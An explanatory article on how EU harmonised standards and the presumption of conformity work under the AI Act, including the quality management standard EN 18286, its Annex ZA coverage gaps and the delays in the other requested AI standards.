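# Harmonised standards, presumption of conformity and common specifications under the EU AI Act

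## How EU product law uses technical standards

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few practices, sets technical requirements for AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and places separate duties on companies that build general-purpose models. The technical requirements are short and broad. For instance, a system in a sensitive use must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy", but the Act does not give a figure for any particular use. EU legislators left such details to technical standards, documents in which engineers, companies and other interested parties agree on how to build, test or document something.

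A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards body writes at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to support an EU law. The standard gains legal effect when the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, a step called citation. A product that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must accept that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. This arrangement is about forty years old and already applies to toys, lifts and medical devices. Much of the AI Act is easier to understand as a late addition to this body of product law.

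### From detailed rules to essential requirements

Before 1985 the European Community tried to remove trade barriers by writing technical specifications into its legislation. A directive on a single type of product could contain pages of dimensions and test methods, and national governments had to agree on it unanimously. Negotiations took years, and the technology was sometimes outdated by the time they ended.

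In May 1985 the governments changed course with a resolution on what became known as the New Approach. According to the European Commission's reply to a 2025 inquiry by the European Ombudsman, legislation would contain only "essential requirements", and harmonised standards would supply the technical details. An essential requirement specifies a result, such as a toy that does not choke a child, but not how to achieve it. Legislators could agree on results much faster than on test methods, and engineers could revise a test method without a change to the law.

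Three organisations write the standards. CEN covers most products, CENELEC covers electrical ones and ETSI covers telecommunications. They are private bodies, although EU law recognises them and the EU helps to fund them. The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France.

The New Approach left each product law with its own definitions and procedures, which diverged over two decades. The New Legislative Framework of 2008 made them more consistent. The framework began as two acts adopted on the same day, according to *European product act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament (Ashton, 2026). Decision 768/2008 is a set of model provisions that legislators copy into each new product law. Regulation 765/2008 covers accreditation, the public control of the bodies that assess products.

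Many of the model provisions concern conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law before it goes on sale. Sometimes the manufacturer does the check alone. For riskier products, the law may require a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, describe a range of routes, from internal control to full quality assurance with a third party involved. After completing any of these routes, the manufacturer affixes the CE mark.

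### A toy, from the law to the shop

The EU's Toy Safety Directive of 2009, which a newer regulation will replace from 2030, has an essential requirement to prevent choking: toys for children under three, and any parts that come off them, must be too large for a child to swallow or inhale. For a teddy bear with plastic eyes, the directive does not specify how large a detached eye must be or how hard a child might pull on it.

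Both are in EN 71-1, the European standard on the mechanical and physical properties of toys. A laboratory twists the bear's eye and pulls it with a force of up to 90 newtons, about the weight of nine kilograms. It places any part that comes loose in a cylinder about 32 millimetres across, which represents a young child's throat. If the part fits entirely inside, the bear fails. The Commission has cited EN 71-1, so a manufacturer whose bear passes can rely on the presumption for the choking requirement. Other parts of the EN 71 series cover flammability and toxic substances in the dye, so the manufacturer cannot rely on EN 71-1 for those.

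The manufacturer then analyses the bear's hazards, assembles a technical file with the test reports, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the label. If it has applied cited standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements, it may carry out the whole assessment itself. If it has instead invented a new way of fastening the eyes, and the tests in EN 71-1 do not suit it, the manufacturer may still sell the bear. But it must first send a specimen to a notified body for examination, pay a fee and wait for the result.

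No authority approves the bear before it reaches the shop. National market surveillance authorities check only a small sample of goods afterwards, 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, according to Ashton. Toys made up 16% of the products in the EU's 4,671 alerts about dangerous non-food goods in 2025, second to cosmetics. Between April and June 2025, authorities examined toys and small electronic devices on four major online marketplaces. They found 55% of the products non-compliant, and laboratory tests put the share of dangerous ones at 84%. The inspectors looked where they expected problems, so these rates don't represent toys in general. But they do show that a CE mark, which is the manufacturer's own claim, proves little by itself. For the system to work, somebody has to test a fair number of these claims.

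### How a standard gains its legal effect

*Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), on European standardisation, sets out the rules for getting from a legal requirement to a cited standard. The Commission normally first announces its plans in an annual work programme, though it may skip that step in urgent cases. It consults the standards bodies and the EU-funded organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental interests and workers. A committee of national governments then votes on the draft. The result is a standardisation request, a formal decision that sets what the standards must contain and when they are due.

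The standards bodies have one month to accept or refuse a request. The Commission cannot compel them, even when a deadline slips. Since a 2022 amendment, only the representatives of national standards bodies may decide whether to accept a request, whether to start the work items it needs and whether to adopt the finished text. The change most affected ETSI, whose members include individual companies.

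Technical committees draft the standards. The committee for AI is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up jointly in June 2021. Experts join through their national standards bodies and write in a controlled vocabulary. According to Bisconti and Galisai, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. The verb determines what a company must do to claim that it has followed the standard. While a European standard is being drafted, national bodies may not publish competing standards, and once it is published they must withdraw any that conflict with it.

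Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. They attend meetings, explain the law and comment on drafts, but they do not vote or write any of the text. Under the AI request, CEN and CENELEC must also report to the Commission every six months.

Each harmonised standard has an annex, usually called Annex Z, with a table that matches its clauses to provisions of the law. The table determines how far the presumption of conformity extends. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a vague match weakens the presumption and invites litigation, while a clause-by-clause match gives companies and authorities a stable target.

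A finished draft goes out for public enquiry, when anyone with an interest can read and comment on it, and then to a formal vote of the national bodies. Regulation 1025/2012 sets who may vote on adoption, and the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC govern the enquiry and the voting procedure.

After a standard is adopted, the Commission and the standards body together assess whether it fulfils the request. In many sectors the Commission relies on outside consultants for this, and Bisconti and Galisai describe independent consultants scrutinising Annex Z. For AI the Commission has chosen to use its own staff, and it told the Ombudsman that the AI Office, its department for the AI Act, would do the review with help from the Joint Research Centre, its scientific service. The reviewers' checklist covers, among other things, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether independent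 testers could reproduce the tests.

If the standard satisfies the requirements it aims to cover, the Commission must publish its reference "without delay". Until then, the standard has no legal effect under the law in question, even if CEN has adopted it and copies are on sale. A company that follows the standard before its reference is published may be doing sound engineering, but it cannot claim the presumption of conformity.

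The Commission can also withdraw a citation. Under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, a member state or the European Parliament may lodge a formal objection, with a detailed explanation, if it considers that a standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it aims to cover. The Commission then consults the relevant committee and decides. If the standard has not yet been cited, the Commission can publish the reference, refuse to publish it, or publish it with a restriction that excludes certain clauses from the presumption. If the standard has already been cited, the Commission can keep, restrict or withdraw the reference, and withdrawal ends the presumption. Companies, consumer groups and individual citizens have no right to lodge an objection themselves, so they have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do it.

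In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation that would repeal the current one, from 2012, as Adach (2026) notes in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), requests for standards would carry clearer deadlines, companies could use interim documents to support conformity before a full standard is ready, and outside standards organisations could contribute to urgent or highly specialised work. The Commission estimates that the average time to develop a standard would fall from six years to four. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, still have to agree, so for now the 2012 rules govern the AI standards. Lobbying was under way by 3 December, when three business groups used SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal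 for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) to call for a stronger voice for small firms.

### What the presumption does, and where it stops

Without a cited standard, a company has to justify how its own solution meets a broadly worded requirement, and an inspector who finds the justification thin can demand more. If there is a cited standard, the company can instead show that it followed it. The European Commission, in its public FAQ on AI standards, says this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which then have to disprove conformity. According to Bisconti and Galisai, a provider need not defend its own method in detail, because it can refer to a shared one whose adequacy others have already evaluated.

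An authority can still challenge a claim of conformity based on a cited standard, so the Commission overstated the presumption when, in its reply to the Ombudsman, it called manufacturers that rely on such standards "automatically deemed compliant". The authority can show that the company did not actually follow the standard, in which case the presumption never arose. This is easy for the teddy bear, because a second laboratory can repeat the pull test. The authority can also accept that the company followed the standard and show that the product still fails the legal requirement. This takes much more work, because the authority needs evidence about the requirement itself and may end up arguing that the standard is defective. Under EU product laws, when an authority traces a failure to a shortcoming in a cited standard, the matter can go back to the Commission as a question about the standard,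 which may lose its citation.

The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers, and a company that applies part of a standard gets, at most, the presumption for that part. The presumption applies under product law and does not automatically extend to other disputes. In the *James Elliott* case of 2016, an Irish builder sued a supplier over crushed rock that had swollen and cracked the floors of a building. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the presumption attached to the relevant construction standard did not bind the Irish court when it decided whether the rock was of merchantable quality under the contract. The judgment is better known for holding that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. Partly in response, the Commission moved its citations of harmonised standards from the notices series of the Official Journal to the legislation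 series.

Standards remain voluntary. Regulation 1025/2012 defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory", and a company may always prove conformity by other means. A large manufacturer with its own laboratory and lawyers can defend a different method, but a small one will usually buy the standard and follow it, particularly where departing from the standard means having to use a notified body, as it does for toys.

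### The same rules in the AI Act

Article 40(1) of the AI Act applies product law's presumption of conformity to high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A high-risk system is either used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education or law enforcement, or is a safety component of a product that other EU laws already regulate, such as a medical device. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and models of this kind underlie today's chatbots and agents. A system or model that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to meet the Act's relevant requirements or obligations to the extent that the standard covers them.

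The Commission has requested standards only for high-risk systems. Its FAQ lists ten subjects:

- risk management
- governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping through logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment

By late October 2026, only the quality management standard, EN 18286, was complete. A company that follows it gains no presumption of conformity with the requirements on human oversight or accuracy, because those need their own standards.

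The benefit of following standards also varies within the high-risk category. Under the text adopted in 2024, makers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may assess themselves if they apply the cited standards in full, but must otherwise go to a notified body, like the teddy bear manufacturer. For the other uses in Annex III, providers (the Act's word for those who develop a system or model and put it on the market) assess themselves whether or not they follow standards. A recruitment-software company therefore needs no outside inspection either way, but following a standard puts it in a stronger position if an authority later questions its compliance.

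Article 42 adds two narrower presumptions that need no harmonised standard. The first covers the Act's requirement that training and test data take account of the setting in which a system will operate, including its geography and the behaviour of the people there. A system is presumed to meet this requirement if its provider trains and tests it on data that reflect the intended setting. A simple case would be a hospital triage tool for Portugal that is trained and tested on data from Portuguese patients. The rule is nearly circular, since the provider must show more or less what the law then presumes, and it does not cover the separate duties on errors and bias in data. Under the second presumption, a system with a certificate or statement of conformity under an EU cybersecurity scheme counts as meeting the Act's cybersecurity requirement, as far as the certificate or statement covers it.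 This presumption does not extend to the accuracy and robustness requirements in the same article as the cybersecurity requirement.

If harmonised standards are not delivered, the Commission can write a common specification under Article 41, which is its own technical document and gives the same presumption of conformity.

The Act's obligations for general-purpose models include documentation and, for the most capable models, evaluation under standardised protocols. An evaluation protocol is a written procedure that fixes the tasks, tools, settings, scoring and reporting of a test. The Act uses the term systemic risk for the large-scale harm that the most capable models might cause. The abilities of most concern are frontier capabilities, such as skill in cyberattack, which only the most advanced models have and which could do serious harm. According to the European Parliamentary Research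 Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission has not yet requested any standard for general-purpose models. It points providers to a voluntary code of practice, which they may follow to show compliance but which gives no presumption of conformity.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, in part because the standards were late. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The obligations for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 40 covers standards for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but the only standard published so far is for high-risk systems, whose rules do not yet apply. Providers of general-purpose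 models have had obligations for more than a year with no standard to follow.

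## The first cited AI standard: EN 18286 on quality management

EN 18286, the only AI standard with a citation, covers quality management, meaning the procedures, responsibilities and records that a company uses to keep its products compliant. It contains no test that an AI system can pass or fail. Article 17 of the AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system and lists thirteen elements it must include, among them a compliance strategy, test procedures and a way of reporting serious incidents. The list takes up about a page, while the draft of EN 18286 released for public comment ran to more than fifty pages.

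### Why the Commission turned down ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC, the worldwide counterparts of CEN and CENELEC, had already published an international standard on the subject in 2023: ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems for AI. European bodies can adopt an international standard instead of writing their own, which saves drafting, and JTC 21 had opened a project to adopt this one. But the committee's project dashboard of August 2024 has a note beside that entry: "Will not be harmonised by the EC." The dashboard is an annex to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2024).

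The European Commission later gave its reasons to the Ombudsman. It had compared ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17 and found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals.

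Suppose a recruitment tool ranks older applicants too low. The company that sells it risks lawsuits, lost customers and bad press, but might rate that risk as small if nobody is likely to notice the pattern. The older applicants would still miss out on interviews. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess how their AI systems affect individuals and society. But it lets each organisation set its own objectives and decide how much risk to accept, and the Act gives providers less freedom than that.

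The European text therefore uses different definitions. In the draft of EN 18286, risk combines the probability and severity of harm, and harm includes interference with a person's fundamental rights. Quality means fulfilling regulatory requirements. According to a note in the draft, this differs from ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, where quality also includes what customers expect. A hiring tool that filters out older applicants might satisfy an employer, but it would still be of poor quality under the European definition.

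The Joint Research Centre also wanted a standard centred on the product, from first idea to monitoring after sale, to complement the international standards' focus on the organisation. It suggested that the new standard could refer to useful clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, and JTC 21 broadly followed this approach. The draft's provisions on management commitment, quality policy and corrective action are modified versions of clauses in ISO/IEC 42001, and an annex shows which parts of the two documents correspond. A company that already follows the international standard can reuse much of its paperwork but has to rethink its approach to risk.

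ISO/IEC 42001 has become a European standard. The iTeh Standards catalogue entry *Information technology* lists the Slovenian edition as SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. "EN" means only that the European bodies have adopted the text. A certificate may impress customers, but it gives no presumption of conformity unless the standard is cited under the AI Act.

### From enquiry to citation

JTC 21 started its own quality management standard in 2024, with Adam Leon Smith as project editor. The draft went out for public enquiry on 30 October 2025, seven weeks late, according to the CEN project data in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*. ("prEN" marks a draft European standard.) The draft was the first of the requested AI standards to reach that stage. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that national standards bodies collected comments, and that seventeen partner and liaison organisations,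 including ETUC and the consumer organisation ANEC, could also do so.

The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to the project data in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, and CEN and CENELEC approved the standard on 12 July. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announced the publication at the end of July, declaring that "This standard changes everything." The standard changed nothing legally, however, until it was cited through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

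Some sellers did not clearly distinguish approval from citation. In July BSI, the British standards body, advertised EN 18286 as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) noted that the Commission still had to publish the standard's reference. BSI's phrase is still too broad after the citation, because the standard covers only a small part of the Act.

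### What a provider has to do

The details and clause numbers below come from the enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), which is free to read; the final text of EN 18286 is for sale. Before publication, CEN and CENELEC changed some clause numbers and some rows of the table in Annex ZA. They also added a sentence to the scope clarifying that the standard is mainly for organisations that supply high-risk systems.

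A provider first works out which legal requirements apply to its systems. For each essential requirement, it then chooses whether to comply through a cited harmonised standard, a common specification, some other standard or its own technical solution. The draft illustrates the last option with a maker of AI fall detectors that relies on a method developed in-house. A provider that uses its own solution or an uncited standard must document which requirements this covers, justify the choice and hold objective evidence that the system meets them. For now, every provider must do this for accuracy, human oversight and most other subjects, because the standards on them have not been cited.

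Next, the provider turns the legal requirements into specific requirements for each system. These must be complete, unambiguous, testable and consistent with one another. Test plans must include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. The draft of EN 18286 leaves the numbers to the provider, whereas EN 71-1, the toy standard, fixes the force that a teddy bear's eye must withstand. If a company decides that its hiring tool may wrongly reject one qualified applicant in twenty, an auditor can check that the company set this limit, ran the test and kept the results, but the standard gives no figure to compare the limit with.

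Much of the draft concerns people and suppliers. Top management must set a quality policy and provide resources, and someone in a specific role must be accountable for approving risk control measures. The provider may outsource work but stays responsible for it. A provider that buys training data or has another firm label its data must set criteria for choosing the supplier and monitor the supplier's performance. The documentation must be in an official EU language and written for auditors.

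After a system is sold, the provider must monitor it until it is no longer in use, gather information from customers and logs, and review any change that could affect the risks. The provider must report serious incidents within two days if they involve critical infrastructure, ten days if someone has died and fifteen days otherwise. These deadlines come from Article 73 of the Act, but the draft omitted the article's two-day limit for a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. A company that relied only on the draft's list could have reported such a case nearly two weeks late. Mistakes like this are one reason for the Commission to compare a finished standard with the law before citing it.

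Under the draft, a provider "should consider" consulting interested parties about fundamental rights, both when it conceives a system and when it validates it. The word "should" makes this only a recommendation. An accompanying example describes consultation of workers and their representatives as "essential" for a recruitment system, but examples create no requirements. A provider could therefore follow the draft fully, and claim any presumption of conformity that came with it, without speaking to any job applicants.

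### Reading Annex ZA

Annex ZA matches the standard's clauses to the Act. According to the law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, auditors and authorities will use the annex to check whether a company's quality system covers the relevant obligations. The table below condenses the draft version.

| Provision of the Act | Subject | Draft clauses | Condition or gap |
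|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11(1), first sentence | Technical documentation drawn up before sale and kept up to date | 8.7.1 | |
| Article 17(1), first sentence | Having a quality management system | 4.1–4.4, 5.1, 5.3 | Only to the extent that Article 17 covers the obligations |
| Article 17(1)(a) | Compliance strategy, including changes to systems | 4.4, 9.3.1–9.3.3 | |
| Article 17(1)(b)–(d) | Design, development and testing | 8.3, 8.4 | |
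| Article 17(1)(e) | Choice of standards and other specifications | 4.4 | |
| Article 17(1)(f) | Data management | 8.5 | |
| Article 17(1)(g) | Risk management | 8.1 | Only with a risk management system that complies with Article 9 |
| Article 17(1)(h) and Article 72 | Monitoring after sale | 9.4 | |
| Article 17(1)(i) | Reporting of serious incidents | 9.5 | |
| Article 17(1)(j) | Communication with authorities and others | 7.3 | |
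| Article 17(1)(k) | Record-keeping | 4.5, 8.7 | |
| Article 17(1)(l) | Resources and supply | 7.1, 9.2 | |
| Article 17(1)(m) | Accountability of management and staff | 5.3 | |
| Article 17(2) | Proportionality to the provider's size | None | Not covered |

Smith describes the draft as designed to address Article 17 "comprehensively", which is fair for the thirteen elements of Article 17(1). The draft covers Article 11 much less fully. Its table includes the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires a provider to draw up technical documentation before sale and keep it current, but omits the rest, which deals with what the documentation must contain and prove. A company could therefore be presumed to have an up-to-date technical file without any presumption that the file is adequate.

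The condition attached to the risk management row removes most of its value. Article 17(1)(g) requires the quality system to include the risk management system described in Article 9. Under the draft table, the standard's clause on risk management counts only if that system complies with Article 9. No cited standard covers Article 9, so the provider has to prove compliance by its own means before it can rely on the row. Data management has a similar limit. Clause 8.5 requires procedures for collecting, labelling, storing and disposing of data, but Article 10, which is not in the table, covers whether a dataset is representative or free of harmful bias.

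Article 17(2) is the only provision the table lists as "Not covered". It allows a provider to scale its quality system to its size, as long as the system keeps the rigour and level of protection the Act requires. The draft's introduction mentions that a provider may take its size into account, but an introduction confers no presumption of conformity. A ten-person company that merges several roles or shortens its review procedures must therefore be ready to defend those simplifications itself.

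Several clauses are missing from the table, including those on staff competence, environmental impact, corrective action and periodic review. A company still can't skip them, because clause 4.1, which is in the table, requires a quality management system that meets "the requirements of this document", and those include the other mandatory clauses.

Two warnings follow the table. The first is that the presumption lasts only while the reference stays in the Official Journal, so users should check the latest list frequently. The second is that other EU laws may also apply to the same product. For a hiring tool, these would include data protection and equal treatment law, and EN 18286 gives no presumption of conformity with either.

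### Does the presumption reach Article 17?

Nearly every row of the table concerns Article 17, and it is unclear whether the Act allows a presumption for that article. Under Article 40(1), a high-risk system that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to meet the technical requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III (Articles 8 to 15). Article 17 is in Section 3, on the obligations of providers and others, and Article 72, on monitoring after sale, is in a different chapter. Only one provision in the draft table, the first sentence of Article 11(1), is in Section 2, so on a literal reading the presumption covers only that sentence.

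The wording of Article 40(1) also fits badly because it gives the presumption to systems and models that conform to a standard, whereas it is the provider, an organisation, that conforms to a quality management standard. The Commission's review checklist has the same bias towards products. Under one criterion, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. Article 17 requires resource management and an accountability framework, so a standard written for it could hardly meet that criterion.

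The draft contains the same contradiction. It defines the Act's essential requirements as those in Section 2, but its Annex ZA lists Article 17 under the heading of essential requirements and provides for a presumption of conformity with them.

Other texts support a wider reading. The Commission told the Ombudsman that its standardisation request covers Article 17 as well as Articles 10 to 15 and Article 43, so the same request included a quality management standard. Recital 121 of the Act describes harmonised standards as a means of showing conformity with the requirements "of this Regulation" and does not limit this to one section. CEN and CENELEC present EN 18286 as a clearer route to conformity with Article 17. The citation would also have almost no effect if the presumption covered only one sentence of Article 11.

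None of this settles the matter, because a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it, and neither an annex to a standard nor an implementing decision can extend a presumption beyond what the Act provides. EU legislators had already written a broader rule in the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, which gives devices that follow cited standards a presumption of conformity and expressly extends it to requirements on economic operators, including those on quality management systems. The AI Act has no such provision. A lawyer for a market surveillance authority could argue that the omission was deliberate, though an oversight seems more likely, given that the Commission requested the standard before the Act was adopted.

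No court has had reason to decide the question, because the high-risk rules do not yet apply. The answer may make little difference in an ordinary inspection. Because the Commission reviewed and cited EN 18286, an authority would need good reasons to reject a quality system built on it, even without a formal presumption. The answer could matter more in court. Under the wide reading, the authority has to disprove conformity with Article 17, whereas under the literal one the provider has to prove it, with EN 18286 as strong evidence.

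### A hiring tool and a face recognition system

Software for ranking job applicants falls under point 4 of Annex III. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 43*, self-assessment for points 2 to 8 follows a procedure called internal control. A company selling such software checks that its quality system complies with Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the requirements of Section 2, and verifies that its design process and monitoring after sale match the documentation.

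EN 18286 helps with the first of these checks. Suppose in 2028 rejected applicants complain to an authority, which asks how the company tests its software and responds to reports of errors. The company can hand over its quality documentation and cite the standard. If the presumption extends to Article 17, the authority has to accept that these procedures are good enough unless it can show otherwise.

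The authority will then want to know whether the software treats older applicants fairly and whether the training data were suitable. EN 18286 gives the company no presumption of conformity on these points, so it must rely on its own test results and the justifications it wrote when choosing its methods. A well-run quality system will at least have produced and organised that evidence, which helps in practice even where the standard has no legal effect. If the Commission cites standards on data and accuracy before the rules apply in December 2027, the company can switch to them.

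For a company that sells remote biometric identification, the missing standards have a much greater effect. Its system compares faces in recorded camera footage with a database of photographs, which puts it under point 1 of Annex III. Article 43(1), as adopted in 2024, lets such a provider choose between internal control and an assessment by a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, in demonstrating compliance with Section 2. The assessment by a notified body is compulsory in any of four situations:

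- No harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available.
- Harmonised standards exist, but the provider has not applied them or has applied only part of them.
- Common specifications exist, but the provider has not applied them.
- The Commission has published a standard with a restriction. In this case the notified body assesses only the restricted part.

Applying EN 18286 in full is a weak basis for the company to assess itself, even though EN 18286 is a harmonised standard. The choice between self-assessment and a notified body depends on standards that demonstrate compliance with Section 2, and EN 18286 covers only one sentence of that section. The company has no cited standard to apply for risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. If the rules applied today, it would need a notified body.

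That assessment has two parts, one on the quality management system and one on the technical documentation. EN 18286 can make the first part easier by giving the notified body a detailed common text for judging the quality system against Article 17. In the second part, the notified body examines how the AI system itself meets Section 2. A well-organised quality system does not make it quicker to settle questions such as how often the software may mistake one face for another. The notified body can inspect the training and test data and, if the evidence does not satisfy it, require further tests or carry them out itself.

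The customer determines who carries out the assessment. A company selling to a railway operator may choose any notified body. If the system is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, the market surveillance authority that will supervise it on the market carries out the assessment instead. For police use this may be the national data protection authority, and for EU institutions it is the European Data Protection Supervisor.

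Once the Commission has cited standards for all of Section 2, the company can avoid the outside assessment by applying them in full. If the Commission restricts part of a standard, a notified body is needed only for that part. The Act sets no such limit when a provider chooses to leave part of a standard out, so a company that replaced one testing clause with its own method could face an assessment of the whole system.

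Until the other standards arrive, biometric providers also depend on member states to designate enough notified bodies. The Digital Omnibus acknowledges in its second recital that national conformity assessment frameworks were late as well.

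## Why most of the AI standards are late

The Commission cited EN 18286 in October 2026, a year and a half after its original deadline for the whole set of AI standards. Its first standardisation request, M/593, went to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. They accepted the request but missed the deadline. In June 2025 the Commission replaced M/593 with M/613, which covers the same ten subjects and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline too.

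It seems unlikely that anyone expected CEN and CENELEC to meet the August 2025 deadline. The Commission adopted M/613 on 23 June, ten weeks before the standards were due. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) gave CEN and CENELEC two months to submit an updated work programme, which could therefore have arrived only a week before the standards were due. In September 2025, JTC 21 gave national officials a presentation, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), which listed the new deadline as August 2026, a year later than the date in the decision. The later date was closer to the committee's plans, since it projected in the same slides that the first standards would be ready in the second half of 2026.

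M/613 also tightened supervision by requiring CEN and CENELEC to report every three months, instead of every six as under M/593. The new request expires on 28 February 2027, but iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *AI Risk Management* gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date for the risk management standard. Since a harmonised standard must be based on a Commission request, the Commission will probably have to extend M/613 or replace it.

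### Five working groups and ten subjects

DS, the Danish standards body, runs JTC 21's secretariat, and the committee's experts work in five groups. Working group 1 advises on strategy and is writing a guide to how the standards fit together. Working group 2, on operational aspects, drafts the documents on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. Working group 3, on engineering, handles datasets and bias. Working group 4, on "foundational and societal aspects", has the largest share of the request, covering logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Working group 5 deals with cybersecurity.

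The table below gives the latest recorded stage for each subject. The opening dates of the European enquiries come from iTeh Standards, CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and *prEN 18282* (2026). The German dates come from notices by DIN, the German standards body, including *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and *AI Risk Management* (2026). The entries for July 2026 come from a data sheet by Luxembourg's standards body, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

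| Requested subject | Document | Working group | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 2 | European enquiry opened 7 May 2026; German consultation ran to 11 November |
| Datasets | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | 3 | In development, July 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | 4 | European enquiry opened 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | 4 | German draft edition planned for January 2027 |
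| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | 4 | German consultation ran to 7 October 2026 |
| Accuracy | EN 18229-4 (planned) | 4 | German project opened 4 August 2026, no draft listed |
| Robustness | EN 18229-5 (planned) | 4 | German project opened 4 August 2026, no draft listed |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 5 | European enquiry opened 7 May 2026 |
| Quality management | EN 18286 | 2 | Cited October 2026 |
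| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | 2 | In development, July 2026 |

According to the project records, the drafts on risk management and logging were due to go to enquiry by 12 February 2025 but went about fifteen months late. The cybersecurity draft was a little over eight months late.

Working group 4 has had the most disrupted schedule. In autumn 2025 it was writing two documents, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. The committee's calendar at the end of that year, as ETUC reported it, scheduled the first for enquiry on 23 January 2026 and the second for 11 February. The group had final versions of both by about then, but the committee later split them into five documents. Logging reached enquiry at the end of May and human oversight followed in the summer, but DIN doesn't expect to issue the transparency draft until January 2027.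 DIN opened separate projects for accuracy and robustness on 4 August. Neither entry lists a draft, so these two subjects now look the furthest from completion.

### What held the drafts up

JTC 21 and the Commission have explained the delay differently. JTC 21 told the Council that the standards were complex and the first of their kind, that consensus takes time, and that many of its experts had never drafted a standard before. At the committee's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission officials attributed the delay largely to a shortage of technical expertise.

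The timetable, which neither explanation covers, is also to blame for a good part of the delay. M/593 gave CEN and CENELEC 23 months for all ten subjects, although the Commission itself estimates that a European standard takes six years on average. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 in about two years, which is quick by that measure. The legislators' original plan depended on a new committee in a new field writing ten standards in about a third of the time one usually takes.

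The Commission also sent M/593 before the law was final. It based the request on its own 2021 proposal, and the Act did not enter into force until August 2024. Until then, experts could discuss good risk management, but they could not reliably match their clauses to articles that the Parliament and the Council were still rewriting. This partly explains the first missed deadline, but much less of the delay in 2026. When the Commission issued M/613, it aligned the detailed requirements with the final Act but kept the same list of standards and technical scope, so the experts did not have to start again.

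Reaching consensus is slow, as the quality management standard, EN 18286, illustrates. Experts comment on a draft, the project editor proposes an answer to each comment, and anyone dissatisfied with an answer can file a reconsideration request for the group to discuss. Working group 2 agreed unanimously on the text of EN 18286 in October 2025, but the national standards bodies then voted it down at public enquiry. ETUC reported in February 2026 that the draft fell short on both the number of members in favour and the share of population they represent, and that it attracted 1,288 comments. The group met in London for five days in March to deal with the remaining requests, and the formal vote closed in June. The failed vote therefore delayed the standard by at most five months. The risk management draft had drawn more than 400 reconsideration requests by the end of 2025, before it had reached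 the public.

The evidence for a shortage of experts is strongest for the subjects that are furthest behind. In December 2025, ETUC noted that the dataset standard needed more contributions. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme for standards experts, appealed in *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* for specialists in those two subjects to join JTC 21. According to the European Commission, the programme has paid over €7 million to more than 900 experts across all digital standards. That averages around €8,000 each, enough for only a few weeks of a machine-learning engineer's time.

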